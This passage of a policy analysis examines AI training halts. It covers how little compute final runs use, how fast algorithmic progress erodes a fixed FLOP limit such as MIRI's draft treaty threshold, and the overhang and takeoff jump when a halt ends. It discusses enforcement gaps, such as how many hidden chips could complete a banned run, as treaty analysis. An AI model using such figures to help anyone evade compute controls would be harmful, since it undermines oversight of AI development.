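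Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the comparison to Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The last two columns below use the calculation from the 20% example.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Rise in experiment compute | Rise in research effort |
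|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 11% | 4% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 14% | 5% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 29% | 11% |

Whitfill and Wu's assumption about how companies divide their compute implies that experiment compute would quadruple, which would raise research effort by 74%. The figures from these three companies suggest that assumption is badly wrong, at least for recent years.

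Denain and Wu caution that their shares measure spending, not the number of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail or researchers stop to find a bug, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Spending is arguably the better measure here, because a halt frees chip time, and the freed chips would presumably sit idle as often as those already running experiments.

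The uncertainty about final runs is more serious. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest release of the period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. The true values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but at the upper figure this one model would account for nearly a quarter of OpenAI's research and development compute.

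The estimates also count as research the training run for a large model that a company never released. A halt would forbid that run and any trial run above the limit. It would therefore free more chips than the table implies, but it would end some of the company's most informative experiments.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used for final training runs probably fell in 2025. Its research and development spending on compute was on course to reach about $9 billion, while GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI. The share could rise again. Epoch AI notes in its work on construction delays that, as data centres take longer to build, companies may keep expanding their training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the available compute. If final runs took 40% of research compute when a halt began, moving those chips to other research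 would raise research effort by about 23%.

Companies could also use the idle chips to run more AI researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company will give 35% of its compute to experiments, about 20% to training runs and 5–10% to running its own AI systems for research. Moving the training share to experiments would raise research effort by about 20%. Moving it to AI coders instead would multiply their number by about 3.7 and raise effort by a similar amount, about 22%, if they did all the coding and the model's estimate for human coders also applied to them.

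All of these are one-off gains. When experiment compute triples every year, an 11% increase is about one month's growth, and a 25% increase is about two and a half months'. Whether companies keep buying chips during a halt matters far more than how they use the chips the halt frees.

AI companies would have good reasons to keep buying chips during a halt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that money also pays for serving customers. If final training runs are only about a tenth of research spending, forbidding them would leave most uses of new chips legal. Investors might still become more cautious if they had counted on revenue from future models to pay for the data centres. In that case, a training halt would have some of the effect of a chip freeze, even without any rule on chips.

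### A halt triggered by automated research

The 2029 freeze is the closer comparison for a halt with this trigger, because it begins about 14 months before the automated coder would otherwise arrive. It delays that milestone by only a year. A halt that began after the milestone could not delay it.

Even so, with the late freeze, getting from the automated coder to superintelligence takes about four years instead of 1.33, and superintelligence arrives in about 2035 instead of 2031. The developer thought this slightly understated the effect, because the model leaves out AI systems that speed up chip design and production. Without a freeze, those systems would shorten the time further.

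Compute matters so much at this stage because code is no longer scarce. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that further improvements in automated coding help less and less while the company waits for experiments to finish. Progress then depends heavily on research taste, since better choices get more out of each experiment.

With Eli Lifland's median parameters, better research taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster even with no more compute or coding. If the real world resembles those simulations, freezing the supply of chips might not prevent an intelligence explosion.

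A training halt could be more useful than a freeze in such a case. In the model, taste improves as effective compute grows, which assumes that a company can train new models with its better algorithms. A low enough limit on training runs would delay that improvement.

Since the test, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder has also moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's next update made its forecasts slightly earlier again and added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo puts the current speed-up at a factor of 2 and expects the amount above 1 to double every five months. An automated coder would need a speed-up of about 20, which would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

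If that is right, the start of 2027 is about a year and a half before the automated coder, instead of more than three. A freeze then now looks more like the old test of a 2029 freeze than the old test of a 2027 freeze. The nine-year delay is therefore probably out of date, and a new test might well show a delay closer to one or two years. The update doesn't give new dates for either freeze.

Another change to the model has the opposite effect. The earlier version applied each gain in software efficiency to all the training computation a company had already used, although a better method cannot improve a finished AI model. Suppose efficiency doubles on day 60 of a 90-day run. The earlier version would count the run as 180 days of training at the original efficiency. If the gain applies only to the last 30 days, the total is 120 days.

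The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, so the company has to train an AI model before it can benefit from a better training method. This makes progress after the automated coder somewhat slower, even without a halt. It also makes the simulation better suited to testing limits on training, although its figures for compute and labour growth still date from December 2025.

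The model still leaves out the automation of chip research and production. One of the project's forecasters thinks including it would make a climb of five years or more quite unlikely. Better chip designs can add to a company's computing power under a training halt, though not in a complete freeze. The additional chips would go to experiments and AI researchers, so the four-year climb in the 2029 test is probably too long an estimate for a halt that leaves chip production alone.

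## How long does a fixed training limit hold as algorithms improve?

A fixed training limit would probably hold for a few years at most if algorithms kept improving at the rates researchers have measured. It could hold for a decade or more if the halt greatly slowed algorithmic progress, or if the capabilities it targets need a large model however good the algorithms are. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. How long the limit holds depends just as much on how far it is below the compute those capabilities need today.

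### Why the limit weakens

A training limit counts operations, but the danger comes from what a model can do. Suppose a government wants no new models as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP, and therefore forbids runs above 10^24. The limit works until better methods cut the compute needed for that capability a hundredfold. If G is the size of this gap and g is the factor by which the required compute falls each year, the limit holds for t years:

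t = ln G / ln g

With a 100-fold gap and a 3-fold yearly gain, the limit holds for 4.2 years. Because this time grows with the logarithm of the gap, setting the limit ten times lower adds only 2.1 years if the yearly gain is 3-fold, and about seven months if it is 60-fold.

How long a fixed training limit holds depends on catch-up progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a capability that some model already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, where better algorithms produce capabilities that no model had before. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

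Catching up can be faster than leading because followers know that the goal is possible, can often find out how the leader reached it, and can train a small model on a large one's outputs. These advantages remain if a halt leaves existing models in place. But Epoch AI points out that learning from a larger model doesn't give access to higher capabilities, so developers under a fixed training limit might quickly match the best existing model and then progress more slowly.

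### How fast does the required compute fall?

The figure of about 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They recorded the size, amount of training data and error in predicting standard texts for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted an equation in which error falls as models and datasets grow, and each parameter and token counts for more every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months.

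This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it leaves out post-training and covers only the period before reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI, whose researchers led the study, reports Parker Whitfill's objection that growth could be up to nine times slower without this assumption. A recalculation on newer data gave the same central figure but a wider 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

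Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute, so the differences in capability show what compute alone contributes:

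C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The result depends heavily on which model family is used. Using only Llama 2 gives a gain of 4, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20, and including statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50. The study also excludes models known to have learned from larger ones, so it leaves out one of the main ways of catching up.

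If the estimate holds, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year at constant compute, compared with 0.55 points a year for the actual frontier. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was also about 0.55 points, so developers confined to training runs of one size would still make a step that large roughly every two years.

MIRI's estimate measures catch-up most directly. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, MIRI identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. The median across the scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, is about 60-fold.

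Each line is based on only a few models, so one outlier can change it enormously. At one score, the line implies a 30,000-fold gain per year, partly because it starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, a difference nobody attributes to a week of algorithmic progress. Removing Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model lowers the weighted average to 44 but leaves the median at 16. Overall, MIRI expects a 20-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

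*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall roughly 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it wrote many more tokens and cost more to run.

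Critics of the estimate reasonably object that this swaps training compute for inference compute. That makes the estimate partly misleading as a measure of better algorithms, but less so as a measure of how long a training limit holds, because developers can make the same swap under a limit that ignores inference. Critics also object that newer models are better tuned to benchmarks, and this objection applies to both uses of the estimate.

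Some estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources, including a 2025 guess by Amodei and a study based on the falling price of using models, agree on a 3- or 4-fold gain a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

For catch-up, a 10- to 20-fold gain a year seems more plausible than a 3-fold or 60-fold one. Even a commenter who called MIRI's method unreliable agreed that 3 was too low. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its training compute, and the commenter made a similar prediction of a thirteenth. That date has passed, so comparing the forecasts with the models released since would be an easy way to test the method.

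### A worked example

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from a team at MIRI, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The largest published estimate of a model's training compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which is 500 times the limit. The table gives the years until a permitted run could match a model trained with that much compute and the methods of its time.

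| Yearly gain | At the measured pace | At half the pace | At a quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 11 | 23 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

If algorithms improve at a quarter of their usual pace, they take four years to make one year's usual gain. The last column therefore assumes that a halt slows algorithmic progress more than the AI Futures Project's model implies for software progress, even if all computing power stopped growing.

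All of these figures assume that past gains would continue at a steady rate, but researchers measured those gains while the largest training runs were still going on. Developers used models from those runs to train smaller ones, and learned from the runs which methods work at scale, so progress may slow without them. The gains may also compound less than the formula assumes, since developers improved different abilities in different years. But automated research could speed up progress beyond any of these rates, and one big invention could sharply shorten the time a limit holds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold. A second invention of that size would shorten the 5.7 years in the table by 1.8 years.

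The size of the gap is at least as uncertain as the rate. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its capabilities. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well a month later with roughly a fifth as much, which reduces the gap from 500 times the treaty's limit to 100 times. The gap looks even smaller in the data behind MIRI's catch-up estimate. Grok 4 scored at least 65 on the Intelligence Index in July 2025, and so did DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp less than three months later, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than four times the limit.

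With a 3.8-fold gap, the limit holds for 1.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and for six months if it improves 16-fold. On this measure, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4's score by about the end of 2026 at any of the four rates. A similar benchmark score doesn't prove similar ability in real work, and DeepSeek may have had help from larger models' outputs. Still, the comparison shows that the largest run is a poor starting point for the calculation. A government would need to know the least compute that currently produces the capability it fears, and that figure isn't public for the best models of 2026.

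The gap between the limit and the best existing models also depends on when the halt begins. If a government waits until AI research is automated, the best models may have been trained with much more compute than Grok 4, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would start further below them. But a limit that low would also forbid far more of what companies already do, so negotiators might settle on one near the existing frontier, which would leave almost no gap for better algorithms to close.

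### Lowering the limit

Scher and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to weaken their training limit. They set it slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly as a buffer against that progress, and combine it with lower thresholds. MIRI's later *Summary* of the treaty keeps the same numbers.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
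| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including on models that predate the treaty | Banned |

An international technical body would test new models and use the results to revise the thresholds. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would help because inspectors could see how capable models trained with a known amount of compute had become. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director-general could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

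Either country could therefore block a reduction by refusing to extend it, which would restore the older, looser limit. The treaty also provides for a full review every three years, but that would be much too slow on its own. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to a factor of 27, and a sixteenfold gain to about 4,000.

The technical body would also have to notice when progress speeds up. Ho, Denain and colleagues used simulated benchmark scores to test whether their capability scale could detect this. Under moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of improvement within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed. The body could treat such a signal as a reason to investigate, but the two governments might be reluctant to use it as grounds for tightening a treaty.

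### How low can the limit go?

To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the limit has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. It would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, or in 1.7 years if they became 16 times as efficient each year.

The treaty allows anyone to own up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to complete one of 10^22 FLOP. Once the limit fell to 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would have to monitor clusters that cost about $500,000 in 2025, or accept that their owners could break the rule in about a week.

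Enforcement may become difficult well before that, because governments have to find the unmonitored clusters of more than 16 chips that the treaty bans. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. At the speed they assume, 100 hidden H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. The original limit is therefore already close to what a government can enforce against a determined cheat, and each reduction makes cheating easier. They suggest that the technical body might have to lower the 16-chip allowance to 8.

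The last stage is training on ordinary computers. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer machines. A consumer machine running for a year with similar efficiency could therefore perform 3 × 10^21 to 10^22 operations. In practice it would do worse, because it has too little memory to train a large model quickly. But Scher and colleagues conclude that home computers would eventually become dangerous if past trends continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms.

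### Why the limit might hold for longer

If much of the measured gain came from improvements that depend on scale, the gain would shrink once training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency at 10^23 FLOP, not far below the treaty's limit, improved 2.23-fold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold gap would take nearly eight years to close. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that progress comes in rare leaps separated by long periods of small refinements. If no leap came during the halt, the gap could take even longer to close.

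Their study leaves out post-training, though. Scale-dependence also explains less of MIRI's estimate than of the others. The lines in MIRI's estimate follow runs that reach the same score with less and less compute, so larger runs can't directly account for the gain. They may still have contributed indirectly, by producing models that were used to train the smaller ones. During a halt, those larger models would remain available but would stop improving.

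A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes a more general objection to using past rates. The commenter argues that if the price of computation had never fallen, most of the clever ideas would never have appeared, because researchers found them by trial and error and couldn't have afforded the trials. This is a strong objection to applying past rates to a freeze on chips, but a weaker one for a training halt, since developers would still have the chips to run trials.

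The limit could also last longer if some capabilities need a minimum model size. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. If a dangerous capability required a trillion parameters, the same limit would allow only about 170 billion tokens. A developer would then need a training method that extracts ten times as much from each token and also makes use of the extra parameters.

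Mixture-of-experts designs weaken this barrier. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion at a time, so training it takes about a tenth of the compute needed to train an ordinary model of the same size on the same text. Small models have also repeatedly matched the benchmark scores of much larger, earlier models. There may still be a floor for harder abilities, such as carrying out a long research project, but nobody knows where it is. A government that relied on such a floor would have to keep testing the best models trained below its compute limit.

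## How large is the jump in capability when a halt ends?

A five-year training halt could end in a jump worth roughly two to four years of ordinary progress, if the supply of chips kept growing and governments lifted the halt all at once. AI would probably still be less capable than it would have been without the halt. The greater worry is that developers could make years of ordinary progress within months.

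### What builds up during a halt

The algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that researchers find during a halt but can't yet use at full scale. The hardware overhang is the computing power that builds up during the halt and becomes available for training when it ends. Companies may also be willing to spend far more on one training run than before the halt. This pent-up investment can enlarge a run even without new chips, because a company can use more of its existing chips for the run or train for longer.

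AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly increase capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. The jump in effective compute is then:

J = A × K

Here A is the algorithmic gain since the last frontier run before the halt, and K is the growth in usable training compute. K combines growth in the stock of chips with any change in the share of chips that a run uses and in how long it lasts. If effective compute ordinarily grows by a factor of g each year, the jump equals this many years of ordinary progress:

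years = ln J / ln g

### A five-year halt

Suppose algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and the capacity of the world's chips grows 2.5-fold a year. Over a five-year halt, algorithmic efficiency (A) grows by a factor of 3^5, or 243, and chip capacity (K) by 2.5^5, or about 98. The first full-scale run after the halt then has about 23,700 times the effective compute of the last one before it.

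Suppose that without a halt, training compute would have grown fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold a year. At that rate, developers would have needed 3.7 years to match the jump. If the halt slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual pace, the algorithmic gain A would be only about 4, and the jump would equal 2.2 years of growth without a halt.

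| Algorithms during the halt | Chips | Jump in effective compute | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | Keep growing | 23,700 | 3.7 |
| A quarter of the usual pace | Keep growing | 390 | 2.2 |
| Usual pace | Stop growing | 243 | 2.0 |
| A quarter of the usual pace | Stop growing | 4 | 0.5 |
| Twice the usual pace | Keep growing | 5.8 million | 5.7 |

The scenario in the usual-pace row with no chip growth would be hard to achieve, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. The growth calculation used earlier for a freeze on all computing power implies that algorithms would improve at an average of 63% of their usual pace over the first five years. The algorithmic gain would then be about 32-fold, and the jump would be worth 1.3 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes a stricter assumption, under which a lasting freeze would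 eventually bring algorithmic progress close to a stop. Under either assumption, stopping chip growth shrinks both the algorithmic and hardware overhangs.

The last row assumes that automated research doubles the pace of progress, so that algorithms become 9 times as efficient each year. The jump is then worth more than the five years the halt lasted. Without a halt, though, automated research would presumably have gone at least as fast and larger training runs would have added to the progress, so AI would have been more capable still.

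The limit on the size of training runs determines how much of the algorithmic gain is still unused when the halt ends. If the halt allows runs as large as the biggest so far, developers use each new method as soon as they find it. After five years, their models already benefit from the 243-fold algorithmic gain, so lifting the limit adds only the 98-fold growth in compute, worth 1.7 years.

Suppose the limit is instead a hundredth of the size of the biggest run. At the end of the halt, a permitted run has only about 2.4 times the effective compute of the old frontier run, because most of the algorithmic gain makes up for the smaller size. Lifting the limit then raises effective compute almost 10,000-fold above the best permitted run, equivalent to 3.4 years of progress. A looser limit therefore restrains capability less by the end of the halt but leaves a smaller jump afterwards.

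### Does AI regain all the lost ground?

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes larger runs. In the catch-up model, progress returns to the curve it would have followed without the halt, so a five-year halt ends in a jump of five years' progress. In the other model, progress resumes from where it stopped and at its old rate, so a five-year halt delays all later progress by five years. AI Impacts expects the result to fall between the two but doesn't know where.

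The calculation above implies that the jump would only partly make up for the halt. Without a halt, effective compute would have grown about 760,000-fold in five years, which is 32 times the increase in the first row of the table. After the jump, AI would therefore still be 1.3 years behind where it would have been without a halt, or 2.8 years behind if the halt had slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual pace.

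That 32-fold shortfall comes entirely from assuming that training runs would have grown twice as fast each year as the stock of chips. Runs can outgrow the stock only temporarily, by using a larger share of the chips or training for longer. If runs would have grown only 2.5-fold a year, ordinary growth in effective compute would have been 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. The 23,700-fold jump would then equal five years of ordinary growth, and developers would regain everything except the time needed to train the new model. If algorithmic progress slowed during the halt, they would regain about three of the five years.

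Pent-up investment could also close much of the gap if companies gave more of their compute to final training runs when the halt ended. A company that uses about a tenth of its research compute on such runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could make a run ten times larger by giving it all of that compute, and 20 times larger by also running it for twice as long. It would have to stop its experiments, so a smaller increase is more likely. Quadrupling the run's share of the chips would add about half a year of progress to the jump.

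These figures measure what the chips and methods would allow, but developers may not be able to use all of it. AI Impacts asks how well a company would have done if it had attempted a GPT-4-sized training run in 2018. The company would probably have wasted much of the compute, because nobody had yet learned from the smaller runs in between. A developer should likewise do better on a run of 10^28 FLOP if it completed one of 10^27 a year earlier.

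A halt also interrupts feedback loops in which more capable models bring in revenue, attract investors and skilled researchers, and produce data that helps train their successors. AI Impacts thinks this interruption makes a full catch-up less likely. But a frightening new capability might have led governments or the public to slow AI development, and a halt makes catching up more likely by postponing that reaction.

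But a halt triggered by automated research differs from the one AI Impacts considered in 2023. Existing models would still earn money and help with research, so some of these feedback effects would continue. Developers would mainly lose experience with larger training runs, which revenue can't replace. A jump of two to four years therefore seems more plausible than either extreme, although the range depends heavily on the assumed growth rates.

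### Other technologies after a pause

If overhangs were common, they should appear in the history of technologies that stopped improving while their main inputs kept getting better. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, including the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, which mostly record costs and production over time. It looked for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend, and found no technology that showed the full pattern.

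The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a halt. Progress largely stopped in 1939, when industrial capacity was diverted to the Second World War, and significant gains didn't resume until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, nearly reaching the old trend, and then stopped rising again.

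Some technologies have stalled and then advanced quickly, but the stalls came from difficulties in the technology itself, so they are weak evidence of what a ban would do. The capacity of optical cables levelled off because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, and it later caught up with its earlier trend. Progress in particle accelerators repeatedly slowed as old designs reached their limits, then sped up when physicists invented new ones.

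Actual bans provide few useful measurements. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while manufacturing methods in general kept improving. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but the researcher found no good data on production costs. US nuclear power became more expensive as safety rules tightened after the 1960s. Its supporters hope looser rules would bring back the old costs, but don't expect costs to fall immediately to where the 1960s trend would have put them by now.

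AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace than catch up rapidly. Its search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence for this than that number might suggest, because most of the technologies never had a pause with an outside cause and so could not show an overhang (rapid catch-up after a pause). The conclusion depends on a handful of cases, and the clearest of them, the land speed record, did show a partial overhang.

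Jet engines kept improving whether or not anyone was trying to break the record, because racing cars were a negligible part of the market for them. AI chips could likewise keep improving during a training halt, because final training runs are probably a minority of their market, though a larger part than racing cars were for jet engines.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a more ambiguous case. It greatly limited battleship building, while aircraft and aircraft carriers continued to improve. The United States built warships at an enormous rate in the early 1940s, after the treaty system had collapsed. But it was fighting a world war and would have built a large fleet even without the treaty, so the surge can't be attributed to the limits.

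History is more informative about how bans end. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Scientists have since relaxed some of them, but the field is still more tightly regulated than before 1974.

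AI Impacts thinks temporary bans typically lead to lasting restrictions, because the groups that won the ban are still there when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. If governments replaced a training halt with lasting limits, developers might never use the whole overhang.

### Would chips still improve without large runs?

The worked example assumes that the supply of chips grows at the same rate with or without a halt. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a pause on large training runs would reduce demand for nearly everything that AI progress needs. Chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, companies would build less of the infrastructure for large runs, and fewer people would enter the field. If all of these slowed together, there would be much less accumulated capacity to draw on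 when the pause ended.

AI Impacts adds that emerging technologies depend on hype. Even a temporary ban gives investors reason to doubt that AI companies can deliver what they promised. Venture capital could return soon after the ban ended, but students who had chosen other careers and researchers who had left the field would be much harder to bring back.

If weaker demand slowed chip growth from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, computing power would grow 7.6-fold over five years instead of 98-fold. The jump would equal 2.8 years of progress if algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, or 1.3 years if they improved at a quarter of that pace. Weaker demand would make the jump considerably smaller but wouldn't eliminate it.

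Commenters on the essay reply that a halt on the largest runs would leave most demand intact, because customers would still use existing models and many businesses haven't yet adopted them. They add that existing commitments would keep chip research going for several years. One commenter doubts that people would avoid the field unless a pause lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue.

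These replies are strong because final training runs use only a minority of AI companies' chips, and existing models have become far more valuable since 2023. The essay's argument applies better to a general ban on AI research, or to a training halt that leads investors to expect stricter rules.

The essay's other evidence is a shortage of AI chips at the time of writing. The essay argues that a manufacturer that expands cautiously during a boom would be even more cautious after losing its largest customers. But a shortage means that some buyers couldn't get the chips they wanted. If those buyers wanted them for inference or smaller experiments, they would take many of the chips no longer used for the forbidden training runs.

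At the other extreme, one commenter estimates that a three-year pause would allow a training run 32,000 times larger in effective compute. The commenter multiplies a 64-fold improvement in chips for the same money, a 64-fold improvement in algorithms and an eightfold increase in spending. For chips, the commenter assumes that Nvidia releases three new generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last. But according to Barnett's figures, computing performance per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, or 2.2-fold over three years. With the growth rates in the worked example, a three-year halt would end in a 420-fold jump, worth 2.2 years of progress.

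### The argument that a pause could backfire

Some critics argue that a pause could make the eventual arrival of powerful AI more dangerous. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) tries to show how. It calculates how fast capabilities could rise at the moment when AI can do most intellectual work, which it takes to be the start of takeoff, an explosive rise in capabilities.

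In this model, capability depends on how much developers spend on a training run, how much computation each dollar buys, and how efficient the software is. These three inputs multiply, so the post adds their logarithms. Takeoff starts when their product reaches the equivalent of 10^36 FLOP. Because this threshold is fixed, developers who have more of one input need less of the others to reach it.

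Suppose money and chips supply 26 of the 36 powers of ten when takeoff starts, and software supplies the other ten. If developers had spent more and bought better chips, money and chips might supply 28, and software would have to supply only eight. Two more powers of ten in software efficiency would then remain to be found after takeoff, when AI researchers could find them very quickly. The post uses "overhang" more broadly than the worked example does, to mean all improvements that developers have yet to make, including ones nobody has discovered.

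Larger training runs also speed up takeoff by increasing the number of AI researchers a company can run. After training a model, the company can use the same chips to run many copies of it. If it spends 100 times as much on training, it typically trains a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much data, and can then run 10 times as many copies. The post assumes that research output rises with the square root of the number of copies, so 10 times as many copies produce about three times as much research.

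In one comparison, companies increase their spending on training three times as fast before takeoff, and peak takeoff speed rises from 24 to 52 powers of ten in effective compute a year. Without the effect of extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The post calls these numbers illustrative. Several parameters are arbitrary, and the post's author chose some of them so that takeoff would start around 2040.

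The post argues, without simulating a pause, that one would have the same effect as faster spending if it mostly slowed software progress, because developers would reach takeoff with more computing power and less efficient programs. A training halt does nearly the opposite, since it limits the size of training runs while software continues to improve. If AI reached the takeoff threshold during the halt, its software would be unusually efficient, and fewer improvements would remain for it to find. On that point, the post's reasoning favours a training halt over a ban on algorithm research.

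However, a training halt could greatly increase the number of AI researchers. In the model, a company runs copies of its AI on the chips that trained it, but during a halt the stock of chips can keep growing while training runs stay the same size. According to a guess in a comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and only about eight to run, so the training chips could run 1,250 copies. With 98 times as many chips after five years, the company could run more than 120,000 copies.

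The outcome in the model also changes if AI reaches the threshold only after the halt ends. Companies would then cross it while suddenly increasing their spending and computing power, and the post predicts the fastest takeoff under those conditions. One reply objects that the post treats the room for extra spending as fixed, when it doubles every couple of years as the world buys more AI chips. At that rate, it would grow nearly sixfold over a five-year halt. The reply makes this point to defend raising spending early, but the point also implies that a halt on large runs would allow a larger jump in spending later.

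The model is too simple to settle whether a halt would backfire. It measures only the peak speed of takeoff and leaves out the benefit of the years gained before it. Its results depend on guesses about how much software can still improve, and the author, who reports spending 33 hours on the post, warns that it may be wrong in important ways. The model is useful mainly for showing that the same halt could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on whether AI reaches the threshold before or after the limit is lifted.

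### More time before the danger, less time within it

A halt can delay dangerous AI and still make its arrival more abrupt. Suppose that when the halt starts, the frontier is one year of ordinary progress below the dangerous range of capabilities, and that crossing this range takes another two years of ordinary progress. Without a halt, developers enter the range after one year and leave it after three, so people have two years to study the models in it, find their faults and adapt to them.

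With a strict five-year halt, developers stay below the range until the limit is lifted. If the first full-scale run then takes three months and the jump equals 3.7 years of progress at the ordinary pace, the new model skips the whole range. The halt has then delayed such a system by more than two years, but nobody has had any time with the less dangerous models in between. If the jump equals 2.2 years, the new model falls within the range, and developers take about ten more months to leave it at the ordinary pace.

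Whether a halt followed by a jump is better than smoother progress depends on what researchers would have learned from the intermediate models. AI Impacts thinks a year of safety research is worth more when powerful AI is close, because researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what powerful AI looks like. Smoother progress would also help governments and auditors prepare. But some alignment research doesn't need the newest models, and the extra years before the jump would give society more time to adjust to the AI it already has.

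*Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that critics of a pause have to show both that an overhang exists and that developers would use it up so fast that researchers would have less time with powerful models than they would have had without a pause. If the final rise in capability would have taken only a couple of years without a pause, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. It argues that they probably couldn't, because many of the steps have to happen one after another.

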